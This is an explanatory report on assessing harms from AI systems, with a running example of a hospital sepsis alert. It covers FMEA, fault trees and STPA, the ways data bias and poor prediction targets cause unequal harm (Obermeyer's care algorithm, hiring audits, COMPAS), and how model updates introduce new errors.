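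Transparency was harder to measure, so they assessed it by judgement. The network doesn't explain its outputs, and an alarm could lead an operator to shut down part of the grid. Their remedy was a dashboard that reports each detected fault and shows the operator the measurements behind it. The operator can check these measurements, but even specialists find these faults hard to identify from the data. The dashboard also doesn't help when the network misses a fault, because no alert appears.

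Data drift, a change in the inputs over time, was relevant because grids differ in size and climate, and temperature and humidity affect the measurements. The developers could retrain the network before moving it to a new grid. Once it was in use, they would regularly compare recent data with the training data and respond to any significant difference, for example by retraining. A monthly check could miss a short dry spell, when an undetected fault may be most likely to start a fire.

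Schnitzer and colleagues conclude from the case that the framework is effective. The case showed that two experts could follow the process and produce a reasonable plan in four hours. But they report no thresholds or test results, and nobody compared the detector's performance with and without the framework. The list was also likely to fit the case, because the same project had shaped it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

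The grid case goes from a source to a test and a remedy, with little about what happens to people in between. Engineers have had methods for filling in those steps since the 1940s. One of the oldest is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst takes each part of a system, asks how it could fail, and works forward to the effect. For the example alert, some of the rows might look like this:

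| Part | Possible failure | Effect on the ward | What could prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Vital signs entered hours late | The model scores a patient on old data | A nurse sees that the patient looks worse |
| Model | Low score for a patient with sepsis | No warning | Staff notice the symptoms |
| Model | High score for a patient without sepsis | A nurse leaves another patient to respond | A colleague covers for the nurse |
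| Paging software | A correct warning gets lost | No warning, although the model was right | Staff notice the symptoms |

An FMEA covers the equipment item by item, so the assessor is unlikely to forget the pagers. It also shows where different failures depend on the same protection, as in the second and fourth rows here.

It works less well for the model itself. Engineers can list the ways a pump's valves and seals fail, but a neural network has no comparable parts. The assessor therefore has to treat the whole model as one part with a few possible failures, such as a score that is too low or too late. The assessor can record in the table that the model might miss a patient, but not which patients or why.

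FMEA also usually considers one failure at a time. Late vital signs may be harmless when an experienced nurse is on duty, and an inexperienced nurse may cope well when the records are up to date. The table doesn't prompt the assessor to consider what happens when the vital signs are late and the nurse is inexperienced.

### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis starts from the other end. The analyst picks one bad event, puts it at the top and works backwards through its causes. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough. This is a small tree for the example alert, with probabilities for a patient who has sepsis:

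```
Treatment starts late (0.06)
└─ AND
   ├─ The model misses the patient (0.20)
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Training data had few similar patients
   │     └─ Vital signs are missing or out of date
   └─ Staff miss the patient too (0.30)
      └─ OR
         ├─ The symptoms are hard to spot
         └─ Nobody has time to check
```

At the AND gate, the assessor multiplies the two probabilities to get 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 60 of the 1,000 patients with sepsis each year. Out-of-date vital signs could mislead both the model and the staff. The section "Estimating probability and severity under uncertainty" covers this dependence between safeguards.

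A tree makes it easy to see where a new failure fits. The paging software that loses 5% of correct warnings adds a second way for a warning not to arrive to the left-hand branch, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. The two ways can't both happen to the same patient, so the assessor adds their probabilities to get 0.24. Multiplying by 0.30 gives 0.072, or 72 late treatments, which includes the same 12 extra as before.

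The tree also shows where a remedy would help most. Halving the staff's miss rate would prevent 36 of those 72 late treatments, while repairing the pagers completely would prevent 12. The choice also depends on cost, since repairing a pager system may be far cheaper than hiring nurses.

A fault tree covers only the event at the top, so other events, such as harm from a false alarm or a patient receiving unnecessary antibiotics, need separate trees. A tree also includes only the causes the assessor thinks of, so it can look complete while leaving out the one that matters. The 0.30 stays the same until somebody changes it, even if nurses gradually stop checking patients because the alert has worked well for months.

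### STPA and the early-warning system for pre-term infants

That last problem is hard to describe as a failure, because the alert works as designed and a busy nurse has some reason to trust it. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, proposed a different model of accidents in the early 2000s because software had made such cases more common. In her model, safety depends on how people, software and equipment control one another, and an accident can happen even when every part works correctly. She and John Thomas developed STPA, a method based on this model.

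Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and wrote a guide to adapting it. One is a real early-warning system for babies, developed at a hospital in the Netherlands and separate from the invented example alert. It predicts late-onset sepsis, which develops after the first week of life, in infants born very early. Doctors find the condition hard to recognise because its symptoms resemble those of other illnesses, and laboratory tests may confirm it only when it is well advanced. Early antibiotics can help, but their side effects are a reason not to treat every baby as a precaution.

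At the time of the analysis, the system was running in "shadow mode", meaning it made predictions that clinicians didn't use. The analysis therefore describes how the system could cause harm in use, not harm that it has caused.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The losses here are an infant's life or health, time, the reputation of the doctors and hospital, patient privacy, and quality of care and technology. The analysts then set a boundary and list the hazards inside it. For clinical use there are three:

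- The physician misunderstands the system's output.
- The physician wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics.
- The physician diagnoses sepsis too late.

Rismani and colleagues drew two more boundaries, around data collection and around model development. The hazards there are closer to risk sources as defined earlier. One is a training set that contains information recorded only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model could learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. It would do well on old records but might give no warning in the hours before anyone suspected sepsis, when the hospital wants one.

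Many STPA analysts also turn each hazard into a constraint, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains. The third hazard on the list would become "the physician must diagnose sepsis in time to treat it".

**In step 2, the analysts draw a control diagram** showing who or what controls whom. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. In one version, the physician is at the top, and orders blood cultures from the laboratory and diagnoses and treats the infant. The warning system's alarms are feedback, which the physician is free to ignore.

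In the other version, the hospital requires physicians to use the system. This puts the warning system above the physician and makes its alarm a control action. The software is the same in both versions, but a false alarm is more dangerous in this one because the physician has less freedom to disregard it.

The analysts left nurses and parents out of the diagram to keep it simple, which is understandable in a demonstration. A full analysis should include them, because a nurse or parent at the cot may be the first to notice that a baby isn't feeding normally.

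In step 3, the analysts identify **unsafe control actions** by asking how each control action could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: nobody takes the action, someone takes it when they shouldn't or does it wrongly, it comes too early or too late, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The analysts found twelve unsafe control actions for clinical use.

A full description has five parts. Put together from the parts in the published analysis, one of the twelve would be:

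| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Controller | The physician |
| Type | Does not provide |
| Control action | An order for a blood culture |
| Context | The infant is developing sepsis, and the system has raised no alarm |
| Hazard | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late |

Not ordering a blood culture is unsafe only in some contexts. It is usually right, since most infants don't need one on most days.

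In **step 4 (loss scenarios)**, the analysts ask why a competent physician would do this. In one scenario, the system raises an alarm late or not at all. The physician takes the silence to mean that the infant is at low risk and waits. The laboratory has no blood to test, so nothing corrects the mistake until the symptoms become obvious. By then, treatment may be too late to prevent lasting harm.

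This can happen without any malfunction, because even a model that performs exactly as its developers promised will miss some cases. The weak point is the physician's belief about what the absence of an alarm means, and a more accurate model could strengthen that belief. Possible remedies include a screen that shows when the system last assessed each infant, and a rule that physicians order tests based on clinical signs whether or not there is an alarm.

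Other scenarios lead back to the data and the model. Developers might choose settings without asking clinicians, or the data team might not consult physicians about what to collect. A single harm can have several causes, such as a gap in the training data and a physician who doesn't know about it. The diagram helps the analyst see who could have corrected each cause.

Rismani and colleagues also found a type of scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes a system faster than its safeguards change. This partly fills the gap in the lists' coverage of model updates. An analyst can use it as a reminder to ask about updates, but not to predict which patients a new version will miss.

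### Whether STPA finds more

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) cites Leveson and Thomas as saying that STPA finds more causes than older methods, in less time and with fewer resources. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports a common view that STPA finds everything the older reliability methods do, and more.

This is to be expected, since the older methods look mainly for failures, while STPA also looks for harm that occurs without one. In the alert example, nurses come to rely on the alert and so catch fewer of the patients it misses. An FMEA might include "nurse doesn't check the patient", but nothing in the method connects that to the alert's good record. STPA helps the analyst make that connection by leading them to ask what a nurse believes when the pager is silent.

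The evidence for STPA is weaker than the argument for it. Leveson and Thomas developed the method, so they are not neutral judges of it. Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on text-to-image models and found STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that come from how a company organises its work. They also describe a hazard they believe nobody had identified before, which is that filters based on English words could affect how language changes. But they later based their guide on STPA, and they don't report an experiment in which separate teams analysed the same system.

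STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions for the text-to-image training data and 17 for the operation of an automatic insulin system, but these counts don't show whether it works better than FMEA, because some of the actions may be trivial or may never occur. A fairer test would be to give similar teams the same system and different methods, then compare their results with what later went wrong in use. Until someone does that for AI systems like these, it is reasonable to expect STPA to find interaction problems that FMEA misses, but it may also miss problems that FMEA would find.

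The older methods may be better at finding a problem like a flat pager battery. An STPA analyst should find it by asking why a warning might not arrive, but an FMEA analyst will find it directly by going through the equipment. STPA also doesn't estimate how often anything happens. It can show that silence might mislead a physician, but a hospital deciding whether to hire another nurse will also want to know whether that happens once a year or once a week. A fault tree can help estimate this if the data is available.

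STPA is also limited because it describes every relationship as control and feedback. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly when people make decisions together or influence one another informally. For example, a control diagram can't easily show that a junior doctor sees the warning signs but doesn't want to contradict a consultant.

### Time and access

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA saves time, while *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Both could be right if STPA takes less time than an equally detailed analysis by other methods but more than most AI teams are used to spending.

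In the text-to-image case, the lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each of three boundaries, or 30 to 36 hours in total. Gathering the information took a further eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The analysis of the grid detector needed only four hours of interviews, but it covered just four entries on a list and didn't trace them through a whole organisation.

The results also take time to use. Rismani and colleagues' guide suggests that each unsafe control action typically leads to at least two to five loss scenarios. With twelve unsafe control actions, the clinical part of the infant case alone could produce 24 to 60 scenarios. Someone then has to decide which ones matter and turn them into requirements. The two 2025 papers on STPA propose using language models to help with the analysis. That could save many hours of drafting and cross-referencing, although people would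 still have to supply local details, such as the fact that the night nurse covers two wards.

Access may be a bigger obstacle than time. Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the development teams. For the infant system, they spoke to people who had built it and relied heavily on a published paper. A hospital that buys a finished product may have neither developers to talk to nor a paper to read. The results also depend on who does the analysis, so Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds study the same system and compare their lists.

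To manage this, the provider of the example alert and the hospital could divide the work. The provider could analyse the data and the model, which it knows best, and give the hospital the resulting assumptions and known weaknesses. The hospital could analyse what happens on the ward, which it knows far better than the provider does. If the hospital has only a day, it should probably use it for the ward analysis, with at least one night nurse present.

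## How data bias becomes unfair allocation and unequal injury

Data bias is a systematic mismatch between a model's data and the people or conditions the data should represent. It becomes harm in stages. An organisation records some people and not others, developers choose what the model should predict, the model learns from the records, and someone sets the cut-off for getting an interview, a place on a care programme or a nurse's attention. Each stage can work as planned and still pass the bias on, so tests of the model alone often miss it.

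### Missing people, wrong labels and poor stand-ins

Under-representation means the data contains too few people from a group for the model to learn what is distinctive about them. If older patients with sepsis often have no fever, but the training data includes only a few dozen of them, the model will mostly learn to identify sepsis by fever.

Training tends to make this worse because developers usually pick the model with the fewest errors overall. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 sepsis patients in the example alert belong to group A and 200 to group B. Raising sensitivity by one percentage point in group A detects eight more patients, and so does raising it by four points in group B. A developer who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer the improvement in group B, which is probably harder to achieve with so few examples.

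A dataset can include a patient but record the wrong diagnosis. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes diagnoses that reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources instead of standard criteria. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in some patients, the training data lists those patients as free of sepsis, and the model learns not to flag people like them. Inputs can also be wrong. For example, pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, vary in accuracy between racial groups.

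Developers often can't directly measure what they want to predict, such as a patient's need for care, so they predict a proxy they can measure, such as the cost of care. A poor proxy can cause harm even when every record is correct.

| Fault | Example | Would more data of the same kind help? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | Few older patients | Yes, if it includes enough older patients | Collect more records from the missing group |
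| Wrong labels | Missed sepsis recorded as "no sepsis" | No, it repeats the mistake | Have clinicians re-check a sample of records |
| Poor stand-in | Cost used for need | No | Choose a different target |

### Health costs as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of a poor stand-in comes from American programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose who gets in. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial algorithm. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

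The researchers used records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm scored each patient using a year of insurance claims, excluding race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. The researchers could see the inputs, the scores and the quantity the algorithm predicted, which is rare for a commercial product, so they could measure any gap between Black and White patients and look for its cause.

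Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Around the 97th percentile of scores, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses are unlikely to explain the gap.

The developers had built the algorithm to predict medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, annual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs, even separately by race, would have found little wrong.

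Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, transport, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that used predicted cost as a measure of illness therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients, even when it predicted cost accurately. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

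Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on places in the programme. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but Obermeyer and colleagues tested that change in a separate experiment, where the effect was smaller. They trained three new models in the same way on different targets and examined the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

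| Target | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding patients with high costs but better at finding sick ones, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff for a programme meant to manage illness.

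The doctors' review was a weak safeguard. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band, the share would have been 18.3%, and by the paper's test the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

### What has happened since 2019

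The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include such improvements in a later release. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 the US Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms that use race and ethnicity.

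That request concerned a different problem, since the care algorithm didn't use race. The same paper describes a kidney function formula with an adjustment that makes Black people's kidneys appear healthier, which could delay their access to a transplant. Removing race from a model doesn't guarantee fairness, because other inputs can carry the same information. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reports that Black patients waited 33% longer than others under an appointment-scheduling model that used employment status, postcode, insurance type and past missed appointments.

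*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the care algorithm using a public synthetic version of the 2019 data. It converted the algorithm's scores into predictions of illness and found no detectable error overall. But the predictions were too low for a group of very sick patients, who made up a third of the data, and too high for everyone else. Black patients were over-represented in that group, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it.

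These findings require different remedies. A score that is too low for all very sick patients needs to be corrected for all of them, which would help Black patients most because more of them are very sick. The remaining gap needs a separate explanation. The data is synthetic, so the exercise is better evidence for the method than for how any algorithm performs today.

### Where the cut-off falls

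The same bias can do more damage at a stricter cut-off. Suppose two groups are equally sick and their scores should follow the same bell curve, but a poorly chosen prediction target lowers one group's scores by 0.3 standard deviations. A cut-off that admits half of the unaffected group admits 38% of the other, about three-quarters of the share it should. A cut-off that admits only 3% of the unaffected group admits about 1.5% of the other, half the share it should. A programme with very few places therefore needs a fairer score than one with many. When places are limited, one person's inflated score also pushes somebody else out.

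Priority rules can also create inequality. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) describes how rules that weight several priorities and rules that rank one priority above another both lead to unequal allocation between groups with different combinations of identities. For example, a housing office that puts families ahead of everyone else will leave single disabled people waiting, even if it measures their need accurately.

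### Hiring systems that look fair in total

Two studies from 2026 examined records from real hiring systems. In both, the overall figures concealed large differences.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The applicants had all played online games run by the screening company pymetrics. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Applicants without a recommendation were unlikely to get any human attention.

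The usual American test is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A statistically significant ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes.

But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. Of 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% showed adverse impact against them, or 10.6% after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact. An average across positions can hide a group's poor results in some of them if it does well in others, but those better results don't help an applicant who was rejected.

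Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, and the study didn't measure whether the games predict performance at work, so its figures can't show how many good candidates lost out. The results do weaken the idea that neutral-looking inputs are enough to make selection fair, because the games contained no obvious demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

The study also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions got no recommendation for any of them, more than chance would produce. Some employers used the same model, so a rejection by one meant a rejection by the others.

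The other study concerns Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and then draw up shortlists by hand. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Men and women had statistically indistinguishable results overall. However, women's shortlisting ratio was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs, and the ratio for women aged 46 to 55 was 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, but the data included only 285 of them.

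People aged 55 and over didn't appear in the data at all, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Their complete absence looks more like a filter or registration problem than a ranking error. This is hard to check because the agency doesn't record whom the search leaves out and the vendor hasn't disclosed how its matching works. The data also lacks candidates' qualifications, so the audit can't show whether the gaps come from the software, the staff or differences between candidates. Comparing shortlisting rates among the people in the data would not have revealed that this age group was missing.

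### Unequal injury in the example alert

The same kind of average can hide unequal injury. The example alert has an overall sensitivity of 80%, but suppose its sensitivity is 85% in group A and 60% in group B. Staff still catch 70% of the patients the alert misses, and late treatment still causes serious harm to 10% of those treated late.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
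| Alert detects | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Alert misses | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Treatment starts late | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Expected serious harms | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Serious harms per 1,000 cases | 4.5 | 12 | 6 |

A patient with sepsis in group B is about 2.7 times as likely to suffer serious harm as one in group A, although group A has more injuries in total. The overall totals are the same as before, so a hospital that checked only overall sensitivity and the yearly count of injuries would miss this difference.

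That ratio holds only if staff are equally good at spotting sepsis in both groups. If they catch only 50% of the missed patients in group B, perhaps because the symptoms are less obvious, 40 patients get treatment late and four suffer serious harm. The rate of serious harm in group B is then about 4.4 times the rate in group A.

The difference in risk is worth reporting as well as the ratio. In the original figures, group B suffers 7.5 more serious harms per 1,000 cases. The same ratio of 2.7 between two tiny risks might matter much less, but a reader given only the ratio couldn't tell the two situations apart.

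### Why the fairness measures conflict

A hospital that requires equal performance in every group usually has to choose which measures of performance to equalize. Besides sensitivity, it might care about the false-alarm rate, which is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert, and precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. When sepsis is more common in one group than another, these three measures generally can't all be equal across groups.

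Take two invented groups of 1,000 patients each. The alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in both.

| | Sepsis in 10% | Sepsis in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 |
| False alerts | 90 | 95 |
| Precision | 47% | 30% |

Precision is lower in the group on the right because it has fewer patients with sepsis and more healthy patients who can trigger false alarms. To raise precision there to 47% without changing sensitivity, the hospital would have to cut false alerts from 95 to 45, lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 4.7%. If it left the false-alarm rate alone, it would need 84 correct alerts, which is impossible because only 50 patients in the group have sepsis.

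The general reason is a short formula. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

correct alerts ÷ false alerts = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (s ÷ f)

If an alert has the same sensitivity (s) and false positive rate (f) in both groups but prevalence (p) differs, the ratio of correct to false alerts also differs, and so does precision. If the alert detects any true cases, the only exception is when it never raises a false alarm.

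This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica accused Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, of racial discrimination because the score's error rates differed by race. Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending for each race. A score can be calibrated in this way even when its error rates differ by race.

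The conflict rules out only certain combinations, so it does not excuse every gap, although developers sometimes cite it as if it did. If group B in the example alert also makes up 20% of admissions, sepsis is equally common in both groups, and the formula does not require sensitivity to be 60% in one and 85% in the other. That gap comes from the data, the model or the patients' symptoms, and better data might reduce it.

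All these measures also rely on the recorded outcome. The care algorithm was well calibrated for cost, so choosing calibration as the fairness measure would have achieved nothing until somebody questioned using cost as the target. Loftus and colleagues make a similar point about parole, where if police unfairly record more violations by minorities, a model can satisfy either measure and still preserve the unfairness.

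### Feedback loops

A biased decision can also affect the data that developers use for the next model. In policing, a model that predicts recorded crime may lead police to send more officers to an area, where they record more crime, which appears to confirm the prediction. In hiring, pymetrics trained its models on clients' current employees, so people hired with the help of one model could become examples for the next, though Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether this happened.

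In the example alert, suppose half of the patients treated late never get a sepsis diagnosis in their records. That removes 18 cases from group A (about 2%), leaving 782, and 12 from group B (6%), leaving 188. A model retrained on these records would have slightly less to learn from in group B, where it already does worse.

The missing cases also distort the hospital's own checks. The alert detected 120 of the 188 recorded cases in group B, so its sensitivity there appears to be 64% instead of 60%. In group A it appears to be 87% instead of 85%. The missing cases therefore reduce the measured gap from 25 points to 23 without making any patient safer.

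Loops like these don't always increase inequality. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell uses this to argue for continuous monitoring, since a single audit in either year would have given a misleading picture of the other.

### What an assessor can check

The simplest check is to break down the results by group, including combinations such as older women. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, cites research showing that chest X-ray classifiers missed diagnoses most often in patients who belonged to more than one minority group. Those classifiers scored above 0.90 overall, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

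This testing is less reliable for small groups. With 200 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. With 20 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%. In the binary case, Modenesi and colleagues test a group only if it has at least 100 observations, including at least ten expected cases and ten expected non-cases. They report groups below these minimums as untested. A hospital should do the same, because finding no difference in a group of 20 provides almost no information about whether one exists.

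The target needs a separate check. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the target is a suitable stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. The assessor can answer it as Obermeyer and colleagues did, by taking people from different groups with the same score and comparing them on another measure of need. That measure should depend as little as possible on the original target. Hospital spending would be a poor check on a score that predicts cost. Blood test results would be better, though they exist only for people who have seen a doctor.

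This doesn't always require a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of three targets in the care data from 1,024 records, about 3% of the total.

Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have a legal reason to make such checks. Article 10(3) of the AI Act, as quoted by Schnitzer and colleagues, requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". Accurate cost records from a broad population might meet most of these requirements, but they would be hard to defend as relevant if the purpose was to find the sickest patients. According to Galdón-Clavell, an agreement in May 2026 moved the compliance deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

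Before seeing the results, the assessor should also write down which fairness measure the organisation has chosen and why. For the example alert, equal sensitivity is a sensible choice because missed cases cause the injuries under assessment. The hospital should still report false alarms by group, since they can lead to unnecessary treatment. For a care programme with limited places, a better measure is whether people with equal scores have equal need. For hiring, the law may require comparing groups' selection rates for each job.

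If the model's sensitivity for group B can't be improved this year, the hospital could still equalize the risk of injury by assigning extra checks to those patients. To bring group B's rate of serious harm down to group A's, staff would have to catch about 89% of the cases the alert misses in group B, up from 70%. That would be difficult on a busy ward, and the hospital would need to measure whether staff achieve it.

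## How model updates create new failures

When a provider learns that its model works badly for some patients, it usually retrains the model on better data and releases a new version. The new version may be more accurate overall and still lead to injuries that the old one would have prevented. Retraining changes which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many, and its users have adapted to the old errors.

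*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that she can offer them a costly support programme. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Nobody tells her, so she keeps trusting its predictions for these patients when she now needs to check them.

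### Why retraining produces new errors

The loss function, the formula that training minimises, usually takes no account of the previous version. A new model that corrects ten old errors and adds five can therefore score as well as one that corrects five and adds none.

Bansal and colleagues measure the difference with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

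compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new model fails in every case where the old one succeeded.

To test ordinary retraining, the researchers simulated updates for three predictions: whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether a patient will die in hospital. They trained each old model on 200 examples and each new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The ranking scores below measure how well a model orders cases by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

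| Prediction | Type of model | Old ranking score | New ranking score | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

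Every new model ranked cases better than the one it replaced, yet it got wrong 24% to 60% of the cases the old model had got right. These figures probably overstate the problem for most real updates, because the new models were trained on 25 times as much data as the old ones, a larger increase than most real updates involve. A model can also rank patients better and still give different yes-or-no answers because its cut-off falls in a different place. A developer could partly correct that by moving the cut-off.

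### The box-sorting experiment

Bansal and colleagues also tested how updates affect users. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI assistant called Marvin suggested whether a box was defective. Players could accept the suggestion, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or ask for a perfect answer and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every suggestion broke even on average. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

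An update halfway through the 150-round game raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of players, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on *small* blue squares. For another group, it also introduced errors on boxes Marvin used to get right.

The update without new errors improved the players' results. After the update with new errors, their results fell and then levelled off. They did worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

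The game's players had no expertise of their own, whereas a nurse on a hospital ward may notice that a patient looks ill whatever the alert shows. But the players found out immediately whether each decision was right, while a nurse may find out days later, or never, so relearning could take much longer on a ward.

### A better version of the example alert

Suppose the provider of the example alert retrains its model and sensitivity rises from 80% to 84%. The new version detects 80 patients a year whom the old one missed, but it misses 40 whom the old one detected.

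| | New version detects | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detected | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version missed | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Harm can still rise even though compatibility is 95% (760 ÷ 800). The old alert reliably flagged patients like those 40, so staff have had little practice in spotting them unaided. If staff catch only 30% of them, 28 get treatment late. Staff still catch 70% of the other 120, so another 36 get treatment late. That makes 64 late treatments a year, up from 60, and serious harms rise from 6 to 6.4.

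A hospital that applied the old 70% catch rate to all 160 missed patients would have expected late treatments to fall to 48. In this example, the update helps only if staff catch more than 40% of the newly missed patients.

The hospital would not have recognized the risk from the sensitivity figure alone. A sensitivity of 84% is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 160 new misses. With the same catch rates, late treatments could range from 48 to 112.

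The loss may be temporary. If staff adapt after three months and then catch 70% of the missed patients, the first year ends with about 52 late treatments, which is fewer than before. But staff may not adapt that quickly, because 40 patients a year is fewer than one a week across the hospital, and an individual nurse might see one or two. Staff would adapt faster if the provider found out what the 40 patients have in common and told them.

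The compatibility score can also mislead if the assessor calculates it over the wrong patients. Suppose the old and new alerts both correctly stay silent for 17,100 patients without sepsis. Compatibility over all admissions is then 99.8%, because these patients far outnumber the 40 new misses. To assess injuries from missed sepsis, the assessor should calculate the score only over patients who have sepsis, and calculate a separate score for false alarms.

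### Penalising new errors in training

Developers can train a model to avoid new errors. Bansal and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which applies only to cases that the old model got right:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old model got right)

The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and higher values increase the penalty for errors on examples the old model got right. Training the new model to imitate all of the old model's predictions would make the two more alike, but it would also preserve the old model's mistakes.

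In their tests, developers could often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) builds on this method by tailoring updates to individual users, aiming for more compatibility at the same accuracy. Tailored updates might suit a doctor with her own software, but they would be hard to apply on a ward where a dozen people respond to the same alert.

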